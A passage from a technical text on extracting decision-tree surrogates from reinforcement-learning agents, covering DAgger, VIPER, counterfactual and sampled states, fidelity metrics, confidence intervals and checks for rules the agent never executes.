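Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, with linear controllers instead of trees. In a kart-racing game, a human player supplied the steering. Plain copying didn't improve with more laps, because the player's laps were all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge of the track. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copied controller often got stuck right against an obstacle, and more recordings of the expert would not have helped, because they never showed what to do at that distance. The controller learned to get free once its training data included these states from its own play.

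The scheme in the last column of the table above is close to DAgger. Engelhardt and colleagues start with 20,000 records of the agent and add 1,000 states per round from the best tree so far. By the end, about a third of the records come from the tree's play. Because trees are fitted and tested repeatedly, a full run over ten depths on Acrobot took 1,189 seconds, against 125 for recorded episodes. They also trained trees on the states the agent had passed through during its own training, labelled with the finished agent's actions. These trees did poorly, even though an agent in training makes many mistakes and so should pass through bad states.

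For someone who wants to explain the agent, the added states have a drawback: they make the training data less representative of the agent's own behavior. In the corridor example, the tree with a single test moves the robot left when it has the parcel and right when it doesn't. This tree matches the agent in eight of the nine decisions of a perfect run. If the tree controls the robot for 20 steps, the robot moves right four times and then pushes against the wall in cell 5 sixteen times, where the agent would grab each time. Labeling these 20 states with the agent's actions and adding them to the original nine records raises the number of grabs from one to 17, alongside eight moves right and four moves left.

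The test "is the robot in cell 5?" now reduces impurity the most. The new one-test tree grabs in cell 5 and moves right everywhere else. It matches 25 of the 29 records, compared with 12 for the old tree, and when it controls the robot, the robot at least picks up the parcel. But it matches only five of the agent's nine decisions in a real run, so its fidelity on the states the agent visits has dropped from 89% to 56%. The four decisions it misses are the agent's moves to the left, which no longer appear in any rule. A tree two tests deep would fit all 29 records, so the drop comes from the size limit together with the new data.

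In larger tasks, the tree's play also reaches states that the agent never visits, and training on these states adds rules for them. These rules correctly describe what the agent would do there, but they never apply during the agent's own play. Analysts should therefore mark whether each training record came from the agent's play or the tree's, because the printed tree doesn't show this.

### Weighting states by the cost of a wrong action

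DAgger counts every disagreement equally. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, gives more weight to states where a wrong action is expensive. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the state value, the expected return when the agent acts from $s$ onwards, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action available there. For the empty-handed robot in cell 3, the state value is 13 and the worst action, moving left, is worth 11, so the weight is 2.

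Each round starts as in DAgger. The current tree plays (in the first round, the agent does), the agent labels the visited states, and the new records are added to the old ones. VIPER then samples a new training set from this pool, with probability proportional to each record's weight, and fits a tree to it with CART. After the last round, it keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. If nearly all actions are equally good in a state, the state rarely enters the training set, and the tree may choose any action there. The design allows this disagreement with the agent so that the tree's limited size is used for decisions that matter more.

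VIPER's trees can be much smaller than DAgger's. Bastani and colleagues described the Atari game Pong with seven features, such as the position and speed of the ball, and trained trees to copy a deep Q-network that won every point. Over 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also scored the perfect 21. The smallest DAgger tree with that score had 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. On cart-pole, VIPER reached the perfect score of 200 with three nodes, which is a single test with two leaves.

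They also constructed a task in which the policy that agrees more often with the agent performs worse. That policy departs from the agent in only a few decisions, however long the episode, but it misses the decision that leads to the reward and earns nothing. A second policy disagrees with the agent in a fixed share of its decisions, takes a different route and earns almost the full reward. A cost-weighted loss correctly ranks the second policy higher for control, but that policy explains the agent less well because it describes a route the agent doesn't take.

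A rule extracted from a mountain car agent is a small example of the same conflict. In one region, the agent that Engelhardt and colleagues recorded did not accelerate, and their tree had a leaf for this. Replacing the leaf's action with "left" hardly changed the return. VIPER weights states by how much a wrong action would lower the return, so it might drop such a leaf even though the leaf accurately describes what the agent does. If the agent is often in states like these, VIPER can omit decisions that the agent makes frequently.

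The weight is also a rough measure. It is based on the worst action, even though the tree may only be likely to confuse the two best. If two actions are equally good and a third is disastrous, the state gets a high weight even when the tree would never choose the third. The weight also counts the loss from only one wrong action, assuming that the agent acts afterwards. In the corridor, the grab in cell 5 has a weight of 2, the same as an ordinary step in cell 3, because a single wrong move there wastes at most two steps. But a tree that makes the mistake every time never delivers the parcel. VIPER can still account for this, but only because the tree's own play repeatedly adds cell 5 to the pool.

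Some agents output action probabilities but no Q-values. For these agents, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability as its Q-value. A state's weight then depends on how unlikely the agent's least likely action is, which measures the agent's confidence and only indirectly how harmful a wrong action would be.

A tree with a perfect score can still make serious mistakes. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and it played perfectly in their test games. A program that checked the tree over all permitted starting positions then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail there. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a test at the top that forces a safer action. This makes the tree a better player, but it was not intended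 to make the tree match the network more closely.

### Asking the agent about artificial states

An analyst who can run the agent's network can get its action for any input, including inputs that no episode would produce. TREPAN used made-up inputs in the 1990s, and the box scheme in the table above does too. For each feature, the box covers the range of the agent's recorded values plus a margin on each side of 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. The scheme samples points uniformly from this box.

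Drawing states at random prevents oversampling and includes states that a good agent avoids. With these samples, a tree of depth 2 was enough for LunarLander, while trees trained on recorded episodes were not enough at any depth up to 10. But a random point may describe a situation that can't exist. Pendulum's observations include both the sine and the cosine of the angle, and two numbers drawn independently almost never belong to the same angle. Engelhardt and colleagues solved this by drawing the angle first and computing both values from it. In other tasks the constraints between features may be harder to spot, and the researchers could not guarantee that every sample met them.

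Sampling states that the agent never visits can make the tree worse, even when those states are possible. In mountain car, the network chose "accelerate right" in a patch of the state space that none of its episodes entered, so training did little to make its outputs there correct. The box scheme sampled this patch, and the trees copied it and played worse at low depth. If such a patch becomes a rule, the rule matches the network exactly, but the agent never executes it.

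An analyst can look for the points where the agent's action changes, instead of querying the agent evenly across states. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) defines a *counterfactual state* as a minimally changed version of a state in which the agent chooses a different action. Such states lie close to a *decision boundary*, the border between regions where the agent takes different actions.

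Recorded episodes often contain few states near the boundaries where the agent's action changes. Suppose a self-driving agent changes lanes when it is less than four seconds from hitting the car ahead, but the recordings contain only gaps above ten seconds and below two. A tree might then put its threshold at the midpoint, six seconds, which matches every recorded decision but is two seconds too high. More recordings of the same kind won't correct this, but querying the agent at gaps of three, four and five seconds will.

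Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, searched for counterfactual states of agents that drive in simulated traffic or play Pong. The agents receive images, in which a small mathematical change tends to look like noise. So the search runs on a smaller network that copies the agent but receives readable features, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Starting from a real state $x$, it looks for a changed state $x'$ that makes the small network $M$ output a chosen other action $a'$, by minimising

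$$\lambda\,\big(M(x') - a'\big)^2 + \text{dist}(x, x').$$

The first term rewards reaching the new action, the second keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Finally, Samadi and colleagues turn $x'$ back into images and check that the agent also switches to $a'$.

The check is necessary because some candidates work only on the small network. Across three agents and three tasks, 61% to 97% of the candidates passed. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0.1 keeps the changes smaller, but for one highway agent it cut the share that passed from 97% to 22%.

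They then fitted a decision tree to these states, described by the time to collision with the cars to the left, ahead and to the right, and printed two of its rules:

- If the times are below 7.34 seconds on the left, 5.96 ahead and 9.64 on the right, change to the right lane.
- If they are below 10.48 seconds on the left, 4.23 ahead and 3.5 on the right, change to the left lane.

The two rules contradict each other. With five seconds on the left and three seconds both ahead and on the right, both rules apply, but one leads right and the other left. Each state follows only one path through a decision tree, so the printed rules can't both be complete paths. Samadi and colleagues do say that the rules simplify considerably, and they don't report the tree's fidelity.

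Even complete rules from such a tree would be biased, because nearly all of its training states lie near a boundary, while the agent may spend most of its time far from one. The number of records in a leaf then shows how often the search ended there, not how often the agent makes that decision. Many of the states may also never occur. Samadi and colleagues found that two earlier methods, which generate whole images, produced a Pong screen with two paddles for the same player and a highway with cars off the road. Directly changing the cars' positions avoids such errors, but a realistic image in which the car ahead is suddenly very close can still show a situation that a careful agent never lets happen.

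An analyst can combine the sources, as DAgger and VIPER already do:

| Source of states | Mismatch it reduces | Mismatch it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own episodes | Rules with no recorded decision of the agent behind them | Rare but decisive actions disappear, and rules extend unchecked into states the agent avoids |
| States the tree reaches (DAgger) | Wrong actions in states that follow the tree's own mistakes | Rules for states the agent never enters, which can displace its frequent decisions in a small tree |
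| States weighted by the cost of a wrong action (VIPER) | Wrong actions where a mistake is expensive | Frequent decisions with little at stake may appear in no rule |
| Random points in a box | Gaps where the agent never goes | Rules for impossible states, or for network outputs that never come into play |
| Counterfactual states near decision boundaries | Thresholds in the wrong place | Rules for rare or unreachable situations, with record counts that don't reflect how often the agent decides this way |

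## Measuring how closely the tree matches the agent

A tree's fidelity score depends on the test states as much as its rules depend on the training states. Analysts should therefore measure fidelity on more than one set of states, and then run the tree on the task in place of the agent.

### Three measurements, in order

1. Record new episodes of the agent with exploration switched off, and compute the share of decisions in which the tree picks the same action.
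2. Let the tree choose the actions in new episodes, ask the agent what it would do in each state the tree reaches, and compute the share again.
3. Compare the returns that the tree and the agent collect from the same starting conditions.

Fidelity on the agent's visited states can differ widely from fidelity on the tree's own visited states. The one-test corridor tree, which checks only whether the robot carries the parcel, has a fidelity of 89% on the agent's visited states. If episodes stop after 20 steps, its fidelity on its own visited states is only 20%, because it makes four correct moves and then pushes against the wall 16 times. Its return is −20, compared with 11 for the agent.

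Fidelity on the states the agent visits measures how well the rules describe its usual behavior, but reveals little about states it rarely reaches, which have almost no weight in the average. Garrido-Merchán (2026) calls this a blind spot in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*. His experiments also show that test episodes should include every version of the task the rules are meant to cover. In a grid game where the agent needs a key to open a door, decision trees that tested cell coordinates did well on the 8×8 grid used to fit them but earned no reward on 6×6 and 16×16 grids. A list of nine rules about relations, such as the direction of the key, still worked on those grids.

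Fidelity on the states the tree visits shows what happens after the tree departs from the agent's policy. If it is much lower than fidelity on the states the agent visits, the tree's mistakes are probably compounding, as they do in the corridor. But a low figure doesn't prove that the rules describe the agent badly, because the agent may never enter the states where the two disagree. Measuring this fidelity also requires a working copy of the agent, not just an old log.

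Comparing returns shows whether the tree can do the task, but not whether it does it the same way as the agent. If two routes to the parcel are equally short, the agent can take one and the tree the other, and both will get the same return. Garrido-Merchán recommends running the agent and its surrogates with the same random seeds, so that an easy or hard start affects them all equally.

When an agent outputs action probabilities, the tree can be compared with either the agent's most probable action or an action drawn at random from those probabilities. Garrido-Merchán treats these as two different policies and computes the difference in their returns, since either may do better. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which copies an agent built on a language model, compares the surrogate with recorded random draws. It also measures how often a new draw from the agent repeats the recorded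 action. This rate is a useful reference, but a tree can exceed it. If an agent picks one action 80% of the time and another 20%, it repeats itself in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, while a tree that always picks the more common action matches it in 80%.

### Agreement on each action

The baseline for any fidelity figure is the score of a single-leaf tree, which equals the share of decisions in which the agent takes its most common action. But even a tree that beats this baseline may fail to reproduce an important action. In this invented example, an agent driving on a motorway makes 1,000 decisions, and each row shows what the tree does when the agent takes a particular action.

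| Agent's action | Tree keeps speed | Tree changes lane | Tree brakes | Total | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 890 | 10 | 0 | 900 | 98.9% |
| Change lane | 24 | 56 | 0 | 80 | 70.0% |
| Brake | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0.0% |

The tree matches the agent in 890 + 56 = 946 of 1,000 decisions, so its fidelity is 94.6%, compared with a baseline of 90.0%. The tree never brakes, so a reader couldn't learn from its rules that the agent sometimes does.

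A table like this, called a *confusion table*, makes the missing action obvious. If there is room for only one number, *balanced accuracy*, the average of the per-action agreements, is a better warning. It is 56.3% here, and a single-leaf tree would score 33.3%.

Top-k agreement is more lenient because it counts a match whenever the tree's action is among the *k* actions the agent rates highest. This is reasonable when several actions are nearly equally good, but it can completely hide the fact that the tree never takes an action the agent uses. Suppose the motorway agent always ranks keeping its speed first or second, and ranks changing lane second whenever it keeps its speed. The tree's top-2 agreement is then 99.8%, as it fails only in the two decisions where it changes lane and the agent brakes. A tree that always keeps its speed would score 100%, even though it never brakes or changes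 lane.

### Weighting disagreements by lost value

Another option is to weight each disagreement by how much it costs. For a state $s$, the value lost when the tree acts once and the agent then takes over is

$$\ell(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - Q^{\pi}(s, T(s)),$$

the state value minus the Q-value of the tree's action. This is VIPER's sampling weight with the tree's actual choice in place of the worst available action.

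Suppose that a tree in the motorway example loses 1 point each time it confuses "keep speed" with "change lane" and 100 points each time it fails to brake when the agent does. The tree in the table loses 34 + 2,000 = 2,034 points over the 1,000 decisions. A second tree might confuse those two actions in 80 decisions but brake whenever the agent does. Its fidelity is lower, at 92.0%, but it loses only 80 points.

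Bastani and colleagues prove that for episodes of $H$ steps, the agent's expected return minus the tree's equals $H$ times the average lost value $\ell(s)$ over the states the *tree* visits. In the 20-step corridor, the tree reaches cell 5 with 16 steps left. Each of its next 11 pushes wastes one step and loses 1 point. The following push comes with five steps left, exactly as many as the agent would need to grab the parcel and deliver it. That push makes delivery impossible and loses 20 points. The last four pushes lose nothing. The total loss is 31, the difference between the agent's return of 11 and the tree's return of −20.

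Garrido-Merchán uses the same kind of identity with the roles reversed. He compares the agent's action with the tree's in the states the agent visits, assuming that the tree acts afterwards. The corridor tree disagrees with the agent once, in cell 5. The remaining return is 15 if the robot grabs there, because the tree then carries the parcel home, and −16 if it pushes, because the tree keeps pushing. The difference is again 31, but it comes from a single decision.

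Either calculation gives the full difference in return, but a mixture of the two does not. If an analyst uses the states the agent visited and assumes that the agent also acts afterwards, the push in cell 5 seems to lower the return by only 1 point. This mistake is easy to make because a log of the agent's play and the agent's own Q-values are often the only data available.

The agent's Q-values also can't show that the tree has found a better action. A deep Q-network takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its estimate for the tree's action is never higher than for its own. To find out whether the tree's action is better, an analyst has to restart the environment from a state where the two actions differ and try both.

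Without any values, one can say very little about return. For rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, Garrido-Merchán proves that a surrogate that disagrees with its agent in a share $\varepsilon$ of decisions loses at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ gives later steps less weight, as the return does. With γ = 0.99, this worst-case bound is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}\,\varepsilon$. The returns of two policies can differ by at most $200\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1%. Garrido-Merchán also computed a second bound from the values at the states where the two policies disagree. His task, with two rooms, a key and a door, had only 16,944 reachable states, so he could calculate this bound exactly. The second bound was tighter than the worst-case bound by a median factor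 of about 13,700, and it was informative in all 15 training runs. Most tasks have too many states for an exact calculation, so analysts have to estimate the values from sampled play.

### Splitting the data and computing intervals by episode

Neighbouring decisions in an episode are often nearly identical. If an analyst randomly assigns individual records to the training and test sets, most test records have a close neighbour in the training set, and the tree can score well by memorising. Assigning whole episodes to one set or the other is safer.

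*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) recorded ten episodes of a car-racing agent on each of three tracks, then randomly split the records into 90% for training and 10% for testing. Trees of depth 16 or more matched the agent almost perfectly on the test records. But the car always started at rest from the same point, and the three tracks yielded 2,310, 2,500 and 3,320 records, all divisible by ten, as they would be if the ten episodes on each track were identical. If they were, nearly every test record also had an exact copy in the training set. The trees drove as well as the agent on these tracks, but the near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that they would match it in other situations.

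A confidence interval for fidelity can be too narrow if it treats decisions from the same episode as independent. Suppose an analyst tests a tree on 20 episodes of 100 decisions each. The tree matches the agent on 95 decisions in each of 18 episodes and on 50 in each of the other two, so its overall fidelity is 90.5%. The usual formula for 2,000 independent decisions gives a 95% interval of about ±1.3 percentage points. But more than half of the errors are in two episodes, and another set of 20 might contain no episodes like them, or five. Treating each episode as one observation gives an interval of about ±6.5 points.

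A *cluster bootstrap* is a convenient way to calculate a 95% interval for fidelity when episodes differ in length, and *Staged Semantic Distillation* reports an interval calculated this way. The analyst draws as many episodes as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement, and computes fidelity over all decisions in the drawn episodes. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same procedure works for balanced accuracy, lost value and agreement on a single action. It is especially important for rare actions, since the motorway agent's 20 braking decisions may all come from two or three close calls.

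The number of test episodes matters at least as much as the number of decisions. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* drew its 100,000 training decisions from 1,000 episodes, about 100 from each. At that rate, its 20,000 held-out decisions would come from only about 200 episodes.

Analysts also need to say whether they pool all decisions or average the fidelity of each episode. The logic agent in Wumpus World won about half of its games, in 23 steps on average, and got stuck for 100 steps in the rest. If a tree matched 50% of the agent's decisions in the games it won and 80% in the games where it got stuck, the pooled fidelity would be 74%, but the average over games would be 65%. Only the pooled figure weights states by how often the agent visits them.

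Such an interval covers only one tree and one agent. To find out whether the method works reliably, researchers have to train several agents and fit a tree to each, as Garrido-Merchán did with his 15 runs.

### High fidelity with poor play, and the reverse

The two Atari surrogates described earlier, the MsPacman one that played poorly despite 82.9% fidelity and the RoadRunner tree that played well with 54.7%, come from *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). Its method fits each surrogate to very few states because it looks for only one on the boundary between each pair of actions. This comes to 36 states for the nine actions in MsPacman and 153 for the 18 in RoadRunner. A fidelity of 54.7% is unsurprising with so little data. The RoadRunner tree still scored well, which suggests that many of the agent's choices in that game hardly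 affect the score.

*ReShap*, by the same first author, fits surrogates to all the states its agents visited in 1,000 episodes and still finds a mismatch between fidelity and return. In LunarLander, a decision tree matched a deep Q-network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression matched it in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. *ReShap* therefore uses return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one, which makes sense if the surrogate is meant to replace the agent.

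The ranking of the two surrogates is clear, but the percentages are hard to interpret. Returns in LunarLander can be negative, and a linear regression in the same comparison earned −1,471% of the agent's return. If an agent's return is close to zero, small differences become very large percentages. Reporting the returns themselves, alongside those of a trivial policy, avoids this problem.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) includes such a policy. Their agent relieves overloaded power lines in a simulated grid by switching connections at substations, choosing from 219 actions. They fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 trees and is far too large to read. They then ran each policy for 100 test episodes of up to three simulated weeks.

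| Policy | Matches the agent's first choice | Top-3 agreement | Mean return | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | – | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 99.9% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 93.8% | 5,581 | 59 |
| Doing nothing | – | – | 1,821 | 3 |

The tree's 78.3% agreement with the agent is less impressive next to a baseline that always outputs action 147. According to the paper, one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always outputs this action, which reconfigures one substation. If the test states are similar, the other 99 leaves contribute at most 10.4 points of the 78.3%, so the baseline would match the agent in at least 67.9% of the test states. Its top-3 agreement might also be close to 99.9%, but the paper doesn't report it or specify whether the top three actions are the agent's or the tree's.

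All the test states also come from moments when at least one line was above 85% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds stored each of these states three times, with a newly drawn action each time. If they split the data by record, the training set also contained copies of the test states.

The tree's average return is probably higher than the agent's. The published standard deviations give 95% intervals of about 5,584 ± 442 for the tree and 4,530 ± 488 for the agent, a difference of 1,054 ± 658 assuming the two sets of episodes are independent. The forest's return is almost the same as the tree's, although the forest matches the agent in 15 percentage points fewer states.

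Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree does better partly because the agent was not fully trained and still chose actions with some randomness, whereas the tree always chooses the same action for the same input. Having the agent always take its most probable action would test this, but the results include only one version of the agent. They also don't include a policy that always takes action 147, so it is unclear how much of the tree's success depends on its other 99 leaves.

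The tree also uses different information from the agent, a difference that neither fidelity nor return would show. Dmitruka and Freivalds scrambled one input at a time to see which inputs each policy depended on. The agent depended most on the load on one line, while the tree depended most on which of a substation's conductors a certain element was connected to.

### The 2020 framework

Dahlin and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that return alone doesn't show whether a surrogate matches its agent. They proposed four measures:

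- the share of states on an evenly spaced grid in which surrogate and agent choose the same action
- the difference between their returns from many different starting states
- the surrogate's mean return, with a 95% confidence interval
- the number of parameters, as a measure of complexity

For the difference in returns, they start both policies from each of $m$ test states and record the returns $\hat V_{\pi}(s)$ and $\hat V_{T}(s)$. The error is

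$$\text{NRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\big(\hat V_{\pi}(s)-\hat V_{T}(s)\big)^2}}{\max_s |\hat V_{T}(s)|}.$$

Dahlin and colleagues count this as a measure of fidelity, but it is closer to a closed-loop test from many starting points. Two policies that take different routes of equal length have an error of zero.

In mountain car, deeper trees matched the agent on more of the grid, and those of depth 7 or more earned about as much as the agent or slightly more. The error in returns hardly changed with depth, so agreement was the better predictor of performance. In cart-pole, neither measure clearly predicted the return of *soft* trees, which weigh all features at every test. Dahlin and colleagues point out that many states in the cart-pole grid seldom occur in real episodes. Because a grid gives every state the same weight, it is better for checking unusual states than for describing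 normal behaviour.

Their car-racing experiment also included kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current image with stored examples. Kernel machines with a fidelity of up to about 60% could not drive at all, although the RoadRunner tree outscored its agent with a lower fidelity than that. There is therefore no general threshold for the fidelity a surrogate needs to perform well.

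### Continuous actions

If the action is a number, such as a force, exact matches are rare and fidelity has to measure distance instead. The mean squared error over $n$ states is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\pi(s_i)-T(s_i)\big)^2,$$

and its square root is in the same units as the action. To compare the error with a baseline, analysts use

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(\pi(s_i)-T(s_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(\pi(s_i)-\bar\pi\big)^2},$$

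where $\bar\pi$ is the agent's average action. A perfect copy has an $R^2$ of 1. A tree with a single leaf that always outputs the average has an $R^2$ of 0, so the baseline is built in.

$R^2$ is stricter than correlation. If the agent's forces average zero and a tree always applies half the agent's force, the correlation is perfect but $R^2$ is only 0.75. $R^2$ also depends heavily on the test states. Suppose a tree's typical error is 0.1. If the test states come from the agent balancing a pole, where its forces vary by only about 0.1, $R^2$ is about 0. If they are disturbed states, where the forces vary by about 1, the same error gives an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

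*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, the study of the pole-balancing tree with the jerky control, names both measures but gives no values for them. It only plots the tree's forces against the agent's. The agent can apply any force between −3 and 3, while the tree, with a depth of at most 7, can produce at most 2⁷ = 128 different forces. Part of the tree's training data came from episodes with noise added to the agent's actions, so that the tree could learn how the agent recovers.

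In the closed-loop test, the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, earning the same perfect return as the agent. However, 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The return doesn't reflect the tree's jerky control, and squared error may not either. A tree that always pushes 0.5 too hard has the same squared error as one that alternates between 0.5 too much and 0.5 too little, but only the second shakes the cart. The study therefore also proposes counting how often the force changes direction.

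A surrogate can also have a high $R^2$ while copying rare actions poorly. *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA through reference and distilled policies* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) fitted surrogates to braking policies in a driving simulator. The policies were not trained by reinforcement learning, and each surrogate adds up the outputs of 400 small trees, but the measurement problem is the same. The surrogates reached an $R^2$ between 0.955 and 0.992 on test data in which the car braked in only about 4% to 15% of records. For the surrogate with the lowest $R^2$, the typical error over all records was 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all of that error fell on the 4% of records with braking, the typical error there would be about 0.23, compared with an average braking command of 0.67. Computing the error for the braking records alone would show whether it does.

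## Finding rules that the agent never executes

A tree can match its agent perfectly and still contain a rule that the agent never executes. Suppose an analyst queries the corridor network for its action in all ten combinations of cell and load. The network outputs "grab" for the loaded robot in cell 1, a state in which the robot never acts. A tree that fits all ten outputs has four rules, one of which is "if the robot carries the parcel and is in cell 1, it grabs". The robot never executes this rule, even though the tree's fidelity is 100% on any set of states.

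Fidelity can't expose such a rule because it averages over the whole tree. The analyst has to measure each rule separately. The *coverage* of a rule is the share of the agent's decisions in which the rule's conditions hold. Its *accuracy* is the share of those decisions in which the agent takes the rule's action. Since exactly one rule of a tree applies to each state, fidelity on the agent's visited states is

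$$F = \sum_r c_r\,q_r,$$

where $c_r$ is the coverage of rule $r$ and $q_r$ its accuracy. In the one-test corridor tree, the rule for the empty-handed robot has a coverage of 5/9 and an accuracy of 4/5, and the rule for the loaded robot has a coverage of 4/9 and an accuracy of 1. The sum is 8/9, or 89%. The rule for grabbing in cell 1 has a coverage of zero, so it can't raise or lower fidelity at all.

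### Three faults and how to test for them

A rule's conditions may never hold while the agent acts. To test for this, the analyst records new episodes with exploration switched off, runs every state through the tree and counts how many end in each leaf. Checking the network's output under the rule's conditions is not enough, because the network can output the rule's action even for states the agent never reaches. In the corridor, for example, it outputs "grab" for the loaded robot in cell 1.

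A rule's conditions may also hold while the agent takes a different action, which lowers the rule's accuracy. Accuracy should again be measured on new episodes, because the tree-growing algorithm chose its tests to fit the training records, which inflates accuracy on those records.

Published numbers are sometimes enough for a rough check. In Wumpus World, the baseline agent of Pawlicki and colleagues turned after only 83 of 2,030 bumps, yet one of the rules extracted from it predicts "turn" after certain bumps. That rule's leaf can hold at most 83 turns, and it can't hold more moves than turns if turning is its most common action. The rule therefore covers at most 166 bumps, or about 8%.

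The hardest fault to find is a rule that often applies and always matches the agent's action, even though the agent's choice depended on something else. Suppose the corridor robot has a lamp that lights up whenever it carries the parcel. The tests "is the lamp lit?" and "is the robot carrying the parcel?" separate the records equally well, so the tree-growing algorithm may pick either. Both trees have perfect fidelity, and no recording of the robot can show which one tests the input that the network uses.

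To find out, the analyst has to change one input at a time and ask the agent again. If the robot still moves left when the lamp input is off and the load input is on, the lamp isn't what makes it move left. The same test works for any rule:

1. Take decisions that the rule covers. For each condition, change that feature just enough to send the observation down the other branch.
2. If the tree's action changes and the agent's doesn't, the agent doesn't depend on that condition there.
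3. Change the features that the rule doesn't mention. If the agent's action changes, the rule leaves out something that matters.

This test can mislead when inputs carry the same information. If the network outputs "left" when either the lamp or the load input is on, turning off one while the other stays on won't change the output, so the analyst should also change related inputs together. Changing one input alone can also create a state that never occurs, such as a lit lamp without a parcel, where the network's output may be as arbitrary as it is for the loaded robot in cell 1. Where possible, it is better to change the environment and run the agent in it.

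*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a deep Q-network that easily beat its opponent at Pong but could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that matter to the network, had marked both paddles and the ball, as expected of an agent that aims the ball past its opponent. But the opponent follows the ball up and down, so an agent can learn to go by the opponent's position. A rule such as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up" might match this agent's moves in nearly every normal game and still give the wrong reason for them.

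*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes another Pong agent that may have depended on something else. It won over 95% of its games, but as the ball approached, it responded to little besides its own paddle, not even to the ball. The paper attributes this to the deterministic movement of the ball and the opponent. These findings come from highlighting what affects the network, which gives weaker evidence than removing an object and watching the agent fail.

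### Whether the agent's own records can produce an unexecuted rule

Pawlicki and colleagues warn that the original agent may never execute some of the extracted rules. For the trees that they fitted themselves, this can't be literally true:

1. Every training record contains an observation that the agent received and the action that followed.
2. Each record ends in exactly one leaf, and no leaf may hold fewer than ten. So the conditions of each rule held in at least ten recorded decisions.
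3. Each leaf takes its most common action. The agent has six actions, so the most common one among ten records must occur at least twice.
4. Merging two leaves with the same action pools their records, which can only increase the count.

The agent therefore did what each rule prescribes at least twice while it was being recorded. (This applies to the trees, not to a list with copying errors, such as the one for the memory agent.)

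The guarantee is weak, because two decisions out of ten is an accuracy of only 20%. All ten records may also come from one episode in which the agent pushed against a wall ten times, and the next thousand episodes may contain nothing like it. Still, if every rule has some coverage, a fidelity of 70% means that the rules' accuracies, weighted by coverage, average 70%, so the main problem in these trees is that the agent often does something else when a rule applies.

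A rule that the agent literally never executes has to come from somewhere else:

- **Artificial states.** The analyst labels made-up inputs with the network's answers, as in the corridor example.
- **States that only the tree reaches.** DAgger and VIPER add these to the training set, and they can be numerous. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) tested simplified policies that kept the original action in some states and took a default action elsewhere. In one case, 75% of the states that the simplified policy visited had not come up when the researchers ranked the original policy's decisions.
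- **Edited or merged rules.** Someone may drop a condition, combine two rules or add a safety rule by hand, and no record has to support the result.
- **Exploration noise.** If exploration was on during recording, a random action may have taken the agent somewhere it would never go by itself. Ten such records are enough for a leaf.
- **A changed environment.** If an agent recorded in caves with a Wumpus later works in caves without one, its rules about stench no longer apply.

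### States that the tree never reaches

Coverage must come from the agent's episodes, not the tree's, because a rule that the tree never uses may describe something the agent does all the time. Vos and Verwer (2023) found a clear example in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* while comparing VIPER with a method that doesn't copy an agent.

A *Markov decision process* is a complete mathematical description of a task: its states and actions, the probability of each transition, and the rewards. With this description, a computer can search directly for the small tree with the highest return. Vos and Verwer use a variable $x_{s,a}$ for how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. If $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward, $p_0(s)$ the probability of starting in $s$ and $P(s \mid s',a)$ the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$, the search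 maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,r(s,a)$$

subject, for every state $s$, to

$$\sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}.$$

The constraint lets the policy act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Further constraints force the policy to be a tree. Each internal node gets one test, each leaf gets one action, and $x_{s,a}$ must be zero unless the leaf for state $s$ has action $a$. A standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs then improves the tree step by step and, given enough time, proves that no better tree of that size exists.

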